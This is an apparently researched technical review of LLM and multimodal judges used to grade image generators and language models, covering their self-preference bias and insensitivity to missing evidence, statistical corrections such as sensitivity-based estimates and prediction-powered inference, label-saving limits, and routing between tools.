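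These numbers measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds to its own captions. With 12 judges, the highest possible result is √11, or about 3.3. InternVL2.5-8B came close to that because the other judges nearly agreed about its captions. A small bias can produce a higher result than a large one if the other judges agree more closely. An agent comparing two tools would need to know the bias in points.

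The method also uses no human grades, so it can't detect a bias that all 12 judges share. If every judge overrated long captions, for example, the method would count length as quality. It would also count a judge as biased if that judge alone gave its own captions credit for a real merit.

The evidence that related models favour each other is weaker. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 ratings of one another were positive. If each rating were as likely to be positive as negative, 9 or more would be positive about 7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors, which reuse parts of its training data or data from later LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suggest a possible cause: a model writes text to which it assigns high probability, a related judge also assigns that text high probability, and earlier work suggests that judges overrate such text. They did not test this explanation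 directly.

These scores are all for captions, so they don't show whether a judge favours images from a generator made by the same company. That question matters more to someone choosing an image generator.

### Grading without looking at the evidence

Lee and colleagues controlled for answer quality in another way, by keeping the answer fixed and changing the evidence. Their benchmark has 1,804 samples, most of which contain an image, a question and a model's answer. A judge scores the answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after the researchers alter the image or question.

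When the alteration removes necessary evidence or makes it contradict the answer, the score should fall. The researchers measure the fall as a share of the largest one possible:

sensitivity = average of max(first score − second score, 0) / (first score − 1)

A fall from 9 to 7 gives 2/8 = 0.25, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives 1, the ideal value. The table shows results for some of the 26 judges.

| Judge | Image replaced by black | Question removed | Both removed | Wrong image | Wrong question |
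|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B, trained as a judge | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Nearly every judge detected when an answer belonged to a different question, but many failed to detect a missing or unrelated image. GPT-5.1's value of 0.19 corresponds to a drop in its rating from 9 to about 7.5 when a black image replaces the original. GPT-4.1 mini's 0.05 could be random variation between runs, so this judge may not have responded to the missing image at all.

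General ability did not predict these results well. GPT-5.1 was a strong model when it came out in late 2025, yet Gemini 3 Pro was far more sensitive than it to missing images. Training LLaVA-Critic as a judge did not solve the problem. Newer models have since replaced most of these judges, and a user would need to test the current ones individually.

An ideal value of 1 is debatable when only the question is missing. If the answer begins "The red car is on the left", a judge can guess the question and check the answer against the image. A high score is then less clearly a mistake than it is when the image is missing. The researchers also tested three judges with an option to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 17% of samples, Qwen3-VL-8B on 26%, and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 6.5%. On the samples they still scored, all three were less sensitive to missing evidence than without that option, partly because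 abstaining removed cases in which the judge had noticed a problem.

Other alterations, such as adding a caption or making a small visual change to the image, should leave the score unchanged. On a stability scale where 1 means no change, the averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Some of this instability is random, because scores for the same input also varied between runs. But LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores did not vary between runs, and its stability was still only 0.82 to 0.93, so the alterations had some effect.

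### Close agreement on checkable images

Judges agreed with people much more closely in two benchmarks published in 2026. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on exam questions that require a drawing, such as a molecule or a musical score. For each image, GPT-5 saw a correct drawing and answered an average of 6.9 yes-or-no questions written for that prompt, such as whether the molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. It graded spelling, readability and logical consistency separately.

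Five experts rated 250 images by GPT-Image-1 from 1 to 10. The judge's combined score had a Pearson correlation of 0.844 with their average rating, compared with 0.165 for the automatic measure CLIPScore and 0.179 for VQAScore, another automatic measure. Wang and colleagues chose the weights in the combined score to fit human preferences, which may have raised its correlation slightly, but the score from the yes-or-no questions alone had a correlation of 0.806.

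*GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generators can follow rules invented for a single prompt, such as a symbol that means "make this object melt". Five experts and Gemini 3 Pro graded 100 images on rule-following, consistency with the reference images, and visual quality. Gemini's scores had a correlation with the experts' scores of 0.963 for images by Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, and 0.966 for those by the open model Bagel. Gemini's average error was between 0.06 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2.

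The correlations in *GENIUS* appear to combine the three kinds of grade. If so, part of the agreement comes from the judge and the experts both giving high marks for visual quality and low marks for rule-following. A judge could show some correlation with the experts for this reason alone, even if it couldn't tell a good image from a bad one.

Both judges also had help that an agent choosing a tool would usually lack. *GenExam* supplied a correct drawing and a checklist, and *GENIUS* supplied hints written by people about what a correct image should contain. These results show that a judge can check an image well when someone has already specified the right answer, but they are little evidence of how well it can grade a poster that only has to look attractive.

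### Agreement on failures, disagreement on good images

A correct reference image is not always enough for a model to grade well. In *LEGO-Puzzles*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) prompted models to draw LEGO objects after a rotation or another building step. Five experts scored the images from 0 to 3 for appearance and for following instructions. GPT-4o also scored them, using the same guide and the correct image.

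| | Images by GPT-4o | Images by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance: correlation with experts | −0.443 | 0.133 |
| Appearance: mean absolute error | 0.82 | 1.80 |
| Instructions: correlation with experts | 0.298 | 0.685 |
| Instructions: mean absolute error | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The judge and the experts agreed almost perfectly on two weak models, GILL and Anole, whose images nearly all deserved a zero. Tang and colleagues conclude that the judge can identify severe failures but not finer differences.

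The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers seem to have compared only five data points, the averages for the five kinds of task. With so few points, a correlation of −0.443 could easily be chance. The errors reported for the appearance of GPT-4o's images suggest that the researchers used averages. The mean squared error (0.716) is smaller than the mean absolute error (0.82), which can't happen with differences between whole-number scores, because squaring a whole number never makes it smaller.

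GPT-4o usually scored the appearance of Gemini's images far too low. Experts gave these images an average of 2.15 out of 3, so scores that were only ever too high could have produced an average error of at most 0.85, but the actual average was 1.80. High scores alone don't explain its errors on images from its own model either, because giving every one of them a 3 would have produced an average error of only 0.75.

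### People and models on separate qualities

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) compared people with model judges on images that have no correct version. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators and rated on a five-point scale which was better overall and by how much. They also compared each pair on six separate qualities, including anatomy, style, and whether the requested objects were present.

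GPT-4o's overall marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.461 with human marks but a Cohen's kappa of 0.176. Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders choose the same mark, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If a person's marks for three pairs are −1, 0 and 1 and the model's are −2, 0 and 2, the correlation is 1 although only one mark matches.

Only one person marked most pairs, so the main dataset can't be used to measure how often two people would choose the same mark. For a subset, Parthasarathy and colleagues compared the marks of AI researchers and college students. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 and the kappas from 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the quality being marked. GPT-4o's kappas ranged from 0.11 to 0.23. These figures suggest that people agree with one another much more than GPT-4o agrees with them, although the researchers describe the models as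 well aligned with people overall.

GPT-4o agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present, but this quality was the least related to people's overall preferences. The other qualities were all strongly related to people's overall marks, though this may partly be because a person who prefers one image may mark it up on every quality. People's marks for correct composition were also strongly related to their marks for the presence of the requested objects, whereas GPT-4o's marks for the separate qualities were almost unrelated to one another.

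The researchers also made simple test images with known answers. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Test | Person | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the human body anatomically possible? | 78% | 52% | 52% | 58% |
| Are the objects in the stated positions? | 99% | 75% | 71% | 91% |
| Does the image have the stated style? | 79% | 62% | 60% | 82% |

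Both judges performed close to chance on anatomy. They often rejected bodies in energetic but possible poses, such as kicking a ball. Asking them for the joint angles first did not help much. The judges were 2024 models, so the results may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows why overall correlation with human ratings should be reported alongside tests of specific skills. A judge that can't recognise an impossible arm may still agree with people on most images, because most images differ in other ways.

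### High correlation and close cases

A correlation depends on how much the outputs differ as well as on how accurately the judge grades them. If true quality has a standard deviation of σ and the judge's random errors have one of e, then

correlation = σ / √(σ² + e²)

With σ at 2 points and e at 1, the correlation is 0.89. If the same judge grades only images of similar quality, with σ at 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are no larger. A high correlation is therefore easier to get on a test that mixes excellent and very poor images than on one that compares only good generators.

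The same judge's accuracy on a pair of images depends on how much they differ in quality. It scores the better image higher 98% of the time when that image is truly 3 points better, but only 64% of the time when it is half a point better. An agent choosing between two good generators mostly compares images that differ by about half a point.

*GenExam* reports a Kendall correlation of 0.675 between the judge and the experts. Ignoring ties, this means they put about 84% of image pairs in the same order and 16% in the opposite order. The reversed pairs are probably concentrated among images of similar quality.

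Small errors can also add up under a strict pass mark. An image passes *GenExam*'s strict test only if it meets every requirement. If a judge wrongly answers "no" to 3% of the questions that deserve a "yes", a perfect image with seven questions has a 19% chance of failing. Such errors would make the pass rate much too low while hardly changing the average score.

A judge can also rank generators well but get the level of the grades wrong. When An and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, the generators kept the same order but their scores were systematically lower. An agent would choose the same generator with either judge, but an image that passes a fixed cutoff under one judge might fail under the other.

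### What a predictor learns from a biased judge

As HPSv2's scores for SDXL illustrated, a predictor can match its training grades closely and still know little about what people think. Let a be the predictor's correlation with the judge, and b the judge's correlation with people. The predictor's own correlation with people must lie within

a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

If a predictor's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the judge's, and the judge's have a correlation of 0.5 with people's, the predictor's correlation with people can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. Predicting the judge well therefore doesn't guarantee even a positive correlation with people. If the judge's correlation with people is 0.844, the figure from *GenExam*, the range is 0.35 to almost 1, which guarantees a positive correlation but is still wide.

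Parthasarathy and colleagues trained a model to predict the aesthetic scores of AesExpert, another model that grades images. The trained model reached a correlation of 0.847 with those scores, while a human evaluator reached 0.671. This doesn't show that the model judged aesthetic quality better than the person, because the correlations only measure agreement with AesExpert.

When choosing between tools, the harmful biases are those that differ from one tool to another, such as self-preference. A judge's accuracy can also differ between tools. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5's grades correlated with human grades at 0.483 for work done with Claude models, but only 0.179 for work done with GPT models.

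Suppose experts would pass 70 of 100 answers from language model A and 75 of 100 from B. A judge related to A passes 80 of A's answers and 72 of B's. A predictor trained on these grades gives A an 80% chance of passing and B 72%. Both predictions are well calibrated against the judge, but a router that uses them sends every request to A and gets five fewer good answers per hundred than if it always used B. Another 10,000 grades from the same judge would make the estimated 8-point gap more precise, and the wrong choice would look more certain.

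A judge that ignores the image has a similar effect. If it gives high scores to any fluent answer, a predictor trained on those scores learns which models write fluently. A model that describes photographs accurately in plain sentences may then rank below one that invents details in polished prose. Switching to a judge from an unrelated model family may not help, because Lee and colleagues tested judges from several companies and many failed to detect missing images.

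## Correcting an estimate for the grader's errors

Comparing a judge's grades with human labels on the same sample can show how large the judge's bias is and how far to adjust its results. Most such methods correct a tool's average grade, but correcting the grade of a single output takes more information.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge that gives pass or fail marks can fail a good output or pass a bad one, where "good" means that people would pass it. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If θ is the tool's true pass rate, the outputs that the judge passes are the good ones it recognized plus the bad ones it missed:

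observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the observed pass rate minus the pass rate expected if every output were bad. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the judge's pass rate for good outputs minus its pass rate for bad ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate. When J is close to 0, small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in θ.

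Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. In the paper's main example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the uncorrected rate is too high for tools with a true pass rate below 75% and too low for those above it.

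### A lead that reverses

Suppose a judge passes 80% of generator A's posters and 75% of generator B's. People check a sample from each and find that the judge passes good posters from both at the same rate but also passes more of A's bad ones, perhaps because A's spelling mistakes are subtler.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
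| Specificity | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.30 / 0.45 = 66.7% | 0.55 / 0.75 = 73.3% |

B is better by 6.7 points, although the judge put A ahead by 5.

To save work, someone might check only B's posters and use B's error rates for both generators. A's corrected rate would then be 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%, and A would seem to lead by 6.7 points. Using A's error rates for both would increase its lead to 11 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general rule for shared error rates:

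corrected difference = observed difference / J

For any imperfect judge that does better than chance, J lies between 0 and 1. A shared correction therefore enlarges the observed lead and never reverses it, so if the ranking is wrong, the correction makes it look more decisive.

Fiedler also derives the error in A's corrected rate when the error rates come from B:

error = [θ × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − θ) × (A's specificity − B's)] / B's J

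where θ is A's true pass rate. For the posters this is (1/3 × 0.3) / 0.75 = 13.3 points, exactly the gap between 80% and 66.7%.

### The MMLU-Pro case study

Fiedler tested shared error rates on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged whether each answer's reasoning led to the correct choice, without seeing the final letter. A third of the questions served as the labelled sample. For the shared correction, Fiedler took the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers only, treating Qwen as the established model and Gemma 3 as a new model without labels.

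The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge before the slash and Gemma 4 after it.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 / −3.8 | −12.7 / −11.5 |
| Shared error rates | −8.9 / −5.7 | −33.0 / −21.8 |
| Each model's own error rates | −3.7 / −0.8 | −0.2 / −6.6 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it far behind, with 95% intervals that ruled out any lead for Gemma 3. The grader, Mistral Large, had marked 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers as wrong, but only 1% of Qwen's. Correcting Gemma 3's score with the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers gave an accuracy of 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

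Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting estimate was too uncertain to use. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3, and the interval for Gemma 3's lead ran from −64 to +53 points.

Some of the judges' errors may have been fair verdicts. The judges graded the reasoning, but the true label depended only on the final letter, so a judge that rejected a correct letter because of poor reasoning was marked wrong. Both judges also had the same sensitivity, 0.746, on Gemma 3's biology answers, which suggests that something in the answers caused the errors and that a different judge might not have helped.

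A shared correction can mislead when two models perform almost equally. On mathematics, the judges were better and J did not differ significantly between the models, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats a low J, or a large difference in J between tools, as a reason to distrust a shared correction, but doesn't treat their absence as proof that it is safe. Checking for a difference in J requires human labels for every tool, which undoes much of the reduction in labelling that sharing offers.

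### The interval and where to spend labels

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the judge's pass rate and its error rates come from samples. Lee and colleagues combine these sources in one formula:

standard error² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate over n judge grades, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. In the labelled sample, people passed m₁ outputs and failed m₀. Extra judge grades shrink only the first term, so beyond some point only more human labels can narrow the interval.

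The published interval also includes small adjustments that make it more reliable when there are few labels. In simulations with 1,000 judge grades and 200 human labels, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between outputs that people pass and outputs that they fail. For an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

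m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

With 200 labels, an observed pass rate of 80% and equal error rates, the formula gives 40 failed outputs and 160 passed ones. If the judge wrongly passes 20% of bad outputs and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, the best split is 67 failed and 133 passed. The researchers suggest first collecting about ten labels of each kind to get rough error rates, then using the formula to split the rest.

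Nobody knows whether people would pass an output until someone grades it, so finding extra failures usually means grading extra outputs. When the error rates are equal, the formula gives roughly the same mix of passes and failures as a random sample.

The human grades already give an estimate of the pass rate, so the judge is worth using only if it improves on that estimate. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, their correction can improve on human grades alone only if both are at least about 0.85. When both are 0.9, it does so for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons. The Arena test treated each visitor's vote as the truth, so disagreement among visitors lowered the judges' measured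 accuracy.

On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1 mini judged comparisons involving six older models, and a tenth of the human votes served as the labelled sample. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar strength.

### Prediction-powered inference

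The sensitivity formula uses the human grades only to measure the judge's errors and ignores what they reveal directly about the tool's pass rate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + (human average − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of several thousand posters from generator A. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge passes 82 and people pass 69. The corrected estimate is 80% + (69% − 82%) = 67%. This is lower than the 69% from human grades alone because the judge passed a slightly larger share of the sample than of the other posters, which suggests that the sample was a little easier than average.

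*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for pass or fail marks this estimate is unbiased at any sample size. It does not involve dividing by J, so a weak judge does not make it very unstable. The method also works for scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to measures of search quality, where people label single documents but each score is for a whole query.

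A poor judge can still add more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's grades. When judge grades are plentiful, the best λ is θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p)), which is 0.63 for generator A and 0.78 for B.

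The next table shows the standard error, in percentage points, that each method's formula gives for the two generators. It assumes 100 randomly chosen human labels for each generator and unlimited judge grades.

| | Human grades alone | Sensitivity formula | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 4.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Generator B | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
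| Difference between them | 6.5 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

None of the methods can confirm B's lead of 6.7 points with so few labels. For the lead to equal two standard errors, people would have to grade about 380 posters from each generator if no judge is used, 640 with the sensitivity formula, and 220 with PPI++.

In Fiedler's mathematics test, PPI++ estimated Gemma 3's lead to within about a point. In biology it identified the better model but estimated its lead at 14 or 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Both judges' estimates used the same random division of the questions, so an unlucky division may explain the error in both.

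PPI++ needs human labels for every tool. Fiedler shows that adapting it to use human labels collected for another tool reduces it to the sensitivity formula, with the same risk of ranking the tools wrongly.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such correction can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and human marks, then

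labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it ≥ 1 − ρ²

For the posters, ρ² is 0.28 for generator A and 0.59 for generator B, so using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most 28% for A and 59% for B. PPI++ reaches these limits when judge grades are unlimited.

They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the tool it grades, meaning here that the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the tool's true pass rate. In that case the judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many outputs it grades.

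For example, if people pass 90% of a tool's outputs and the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are bad outputs. Its fail marks are a poor guide to which outputs are bad. If half of its mistakes are wrong passes and half are wrong fails, ρ² is only 0.20, and using the judge saves a fifth of the labels. A judge that passed everything would also agree with people 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

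The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The marks are pass or fail.
- People label a random sample of the outputs.
- The correction is unbiased and uses only the marks, without looking at the tasks to work out where the judge tends to err.

Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for PPI++. The limit loosens as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tool could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

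Comparing the judge with the tool makes most sense when grading a task is about as hard as doing it, as with exam questions. Checking the spelling on a poster is much easier than drawing the poster. In the worked example, the judge agrees with people on 91% of B's posters, while only 73% of B's posters are good, so the limit of one half doesn't apply.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible savings were below half in nearly every case, even for many judges stronger than the model they graded. The clear exceptions were leading models of the time judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so better judges won't remove it if the graded models improve as much.

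Dorner and colleagues also show why a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank tools in the wrong order when nobody corrects its marks. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of outputs can overrate one tool by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so that agreement rate guarantees the right order only for tools more than 20 points apart.

### Correcting single grades

A corrected average does not identify the posters that the judge graded wrongly. The error rates do give a probability, though:

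chance that a passed output is good = θ × sensitivity / observed rate

For generator A this is 0.667 × 0.95 / 0.80 = 79%, and for B it is 93%. A pass from the same judge is therefore less reliable for A's posters than for B's. But the calculation gives every passing poster from a generator the same probability, whether the case is easy or doubtful.

In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) ask the judge the same question about each pair of images in several wordings, and each wording yields a probability that one image is better. They combine these into a separate probability for each pair, using weights that depend on the images' appearance. To set the weights, the method groups images by appearance and uses a few human choices to weight the wordings within each group. Wordings that gave high probabilities to the images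 people chose get more weight, but the weights stay fairly even when there is little evidence.

Suppose one wording gives 0.9 and another 0.6. If their weights are 0.25 and 0.75 for photographs and the reverse for paintings, a photograph gets 0.675 and a painting gets 0.825. An image that belongs equally to both groups gets 0.75.

Slyman and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o as the judge on 14,400 pairs of images from HPSv2's collection of human preferences. These are the results with ten wordings and 20 labelled pairs:

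| Method | ECE | Brier score | Agreement with human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording picked at random | 0.260 | 0.271 | 67% |
| The most accurate wording on the labelled pairs | 0.127 | 0.152 | 81% |
| Plain average of ten wordings | 0.142 | 0.151 | 80% |
| Learned weights, the same for all images | 0.114 | 0.147 | 81% |
| Learned weights that depend on the image | 0.091 | 0.135 | 82% |

The full method cut the ECE by 36% compared with the plain average and by 20% compared with weights that ignore the image. It needs ten answers from the judge for each pair, but it works with commercial models whose inner workings users can't access.

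It is less clear how much of the gain comes from matching wordings to images. Four groups worked as well as 64, and 20 labelled pairs are too few to fit separate weights for 64 groups. Five labelled pairs also did almost as well as 50, with an ECE of 0.092 compared with 0.088. Two comparisons would help answer this. One would assign images to groups at random, and the other would use the same 20 labels only to raise or lower the plain average's confidence.

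*AtelierEval* (2026) corrects its judge, AtelierJudge, by showing it graded examples. The benchmark tests how well people and language models write prompts for image generators, and AtelierJudge grades both the prompts and the resulting images from 1 to 5. Before grading, it retrieves the three most similar examples from a memory of 600 prompts and images. Each example includes a grade that three experts agreed on and a short explanation of that grade.

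With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the examples raised the rank correlation with expert grades from 0.55 to 0.81, compared with 0.83 for a human expert. The mean absolute error fell from 0.74 to 0.33, compared with 0.29 for the expert. The models had been giving too many 4s and 5s, and the examples made their grading stricter. These figures are averages over four qualities of the prompts and four of the images, so they don't measure image grading alone.

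Similar examples helped more than random ones. In a test with GPT-5.2, the correlation was 0.56 with no examples, 0.62 with random ones, 0.68 with a fixed varied set, and 0.79 with similar ones. AtelierJudge returns a grade without a probability, so its calibration is unknown.

### When the labelled sample does not match the new tasks

All of these corrections assume that what people measured on the labelled sample also holds for the new outputs, but they differ in which changes between the two they can tolerate.

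Suppose the labelled sample consists of easy posters, 90% of which are good, and that only half of the new posters are good. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.8 on both sets. It passes 87.5% of the easy posters, which is 2.5 points too low, and 57.5% of the new ones, which is 7.5 points too high. Prediction-powered inference adds the 2.5-point difference from the easy posters and gives 60%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 57.5%. PPI++ does worse, at 71%, because it relies partly on the human average from the easy posters. The sensitivity formula gives (0.575 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.75 = 50%, which is correct.

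Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity formula, despite its wider intervals, because it stays accurate when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

The judge's error rates can also change between the sample and the new tasks. Suppose the sample contains landscapes, on which the judge's specificity is 0.8, and the new tasks are posters with lettering, on which it is 0.5. If 60% of the posters are good, the judge passes 77% of them, and the formula with the old specificity estimates that 76% are good. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for different kinds of output, such as short and long answers, and then combining the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also has a version of its method for judges whose accuracy varies between groups, and both approaches need labels for each group.

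Single-grade methods have the same problem. In a second test, Slyman and colleagues learned the weights from pairs in which they had spoiled one image, for example by blurring it. They tested the judge on ordinary pairs and assumed that neither image was better, so the ideal confidence was 50%. Their method's average confidence was about 70%, compared with 66% for the plain average, which did not use the spoiled images. In some of the ordinary pairs, one image may have been better than the other, so 50% is only a rough target.

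AtelierJudge's memory and test set cover the same 360 tasks, so it has not been tested on new ones. The examples it retrieves may come from the task it is grading, and the correlation of 0.81 may not hold for tasks without close matches in the memory.

A small check on the new tasks can reveal a large change in the grader's specificity. If people grade 75 of the new posters and 60% are good, about 30 will be bad. Those 30 are enough to tell a specificity of 0.5 from one of 0.8, since the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

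## Whether predictions lead to better tool choices

Correcting a judge's errors makes a tool's estimated grade more accurate, but an agent choosing between tools mainly needs to know how far their grades differ. If every tool's grade is off by the same amount, the same tool still ranks first, though the agent may still misjudge whether any of them is good enough.

Errors that differ between tools do affect the choice. Suppose generator A deserves a 3.6 on a poster and generator B a 3.9. If the errors for the two tools have the same standard deviation e and a correlation of c, the error in the predicted difference has a standard deviation of

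e × √(2 × (1 − c))

If tool B is 0.3 points better than tool A, how often a predictor picks B depends partly on whether its errors for the two tools are correlated. Assume the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for each tool. With a correlation of 0.8, the error in the predicted difference has a standard deviation of 0.32 points, and the predictor picks B 83% of the time. With no correlation, that standard deviation rises to 0.71 points and the predictor picks B only 66% of the time, even though its predictions for each tool are just as accurate.

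### Regret and the baseline to beat

*Regret* is the quality lost by not choosing the best available tool, where a tool's quality is the average grade it would earn on the task. Another version of regret subtracts each tool's monetary cost from its quality before comparing tools. In the example, choosing A has a regret of 0.3. The first predictor chooses A 17% of the time, so its average regret is about 0.05. The second predictor's average regret is about 0.10.

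Any router has to beat a simple rule, which is to find the tool with the best average grade and use it for everything. In at least two of ToolMem's 11 pairs, for example, this rule would have done as well as the agent's memory or better. A router can beat it only on the tasks where it picks something else:

gain = share of tasks given to another tool × (that tool's success rate on them − the best average tool's success rate on them)

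Suppose 80% of prompts ask for landscapes and 20% ask for posters. Tool A passes on 80% of landscapes and 50% of posters, while tool B passes on 70% and 60%. Always using A gives a pass rate of 74%, compared with 68% for B. A router that sends landscapes to A and posters to B raises the pass rate to 76%. If it also sends a fifth of the landscapes to B by mistake, 16% of all prompts go to a tool that is 10 points worse for them, and the gain over always using A falls from 2 points to 0.4. If it sends a quarter of them to B, it does no better than always using A.

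Choosing can do more harm than good when the default is usually as good as the alternatives. In a related case from *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a language model chose among five answers that one model had given to the same science question. Only 18 of the 594 trials had a wrong first answer and a right one among the other four. The chooser corrected 5 of these but replaced 15 right first answers with wrong ones in other trials.

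### Routers on unfamiliar queries

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on two collections of recorded grades and costs. RouterBench has 34,771 queries from seven datasets, answered by 11 language models, and SPROUT has 43,887 queries from six datasets, answered by 13 models. The datasets cover exam questions, mathematics, programming and open-ended requests.

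The routers included nearest neighbours, linear regression, a neural network and two published methods that group similar queries. The researchers gave each router two kinds of description of a query: an ordinary embedding of its text, and the internal state of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, after it had processed the query but before it generated an answer.

In the first test, the routers had trained on other queries from the same datasets. In the second, the researchers tested the routers on each dataset after training them only on the others. The table shows average grades out of 100 when cost is ignored.

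| Method | RouterBench, familiar | RouterBench, unfamiliar | SPROUT, familiar | SPROUT, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.22 | 79.21 | 84.34 | 84.45 |
| Best model for each dataset | 79.25 | – | 86.14 | – |
| Nearest neighbours, embedding | 79.25 | 79.00 | 86.65 | 80.35 |
| Linear regression, embedding | 79.41 | 79.21 | 86.65 | 83.28 |
| Nearest neighbours, internal state | 79.52 | 78.54 | 86.76 | 82.43 |
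| Perfect chooser with hindsight | 91.94 | 91.89 | 97.70 | 97.66 |

On unfamiliar queries, no router in the study beat the best single model. Several matched its score on RouterBench to the last digit, probably because they sent every query to that model. On SPROUT, every routing method in the table lowered the average grade by at least a point. On familiar queries, the routers did improve results on SPROUT, but looking up the best model for each dataset achieved most of that gain.

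Torti and colleagues attribute the failure to the way embeddings measure similarity. When a query's own dataset was in the training data, it supplied more than 95% of the query's 100 nearest neighbours. Otherwise, most of the neighbours came from a single other dataset, usually one with similar topics or wording, and the models' grades there were poor predictors of how they would do on the query. The researchers checked whether the dataset supplying the most neighbours was also the one that best predicted the differences between models, repeating the test for each held-out dataset and each of 13 weights on cost. The two matched in 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. Picking a dataset at random would have matched in about 15 cases on RouterBench and 16 on SPROUT.

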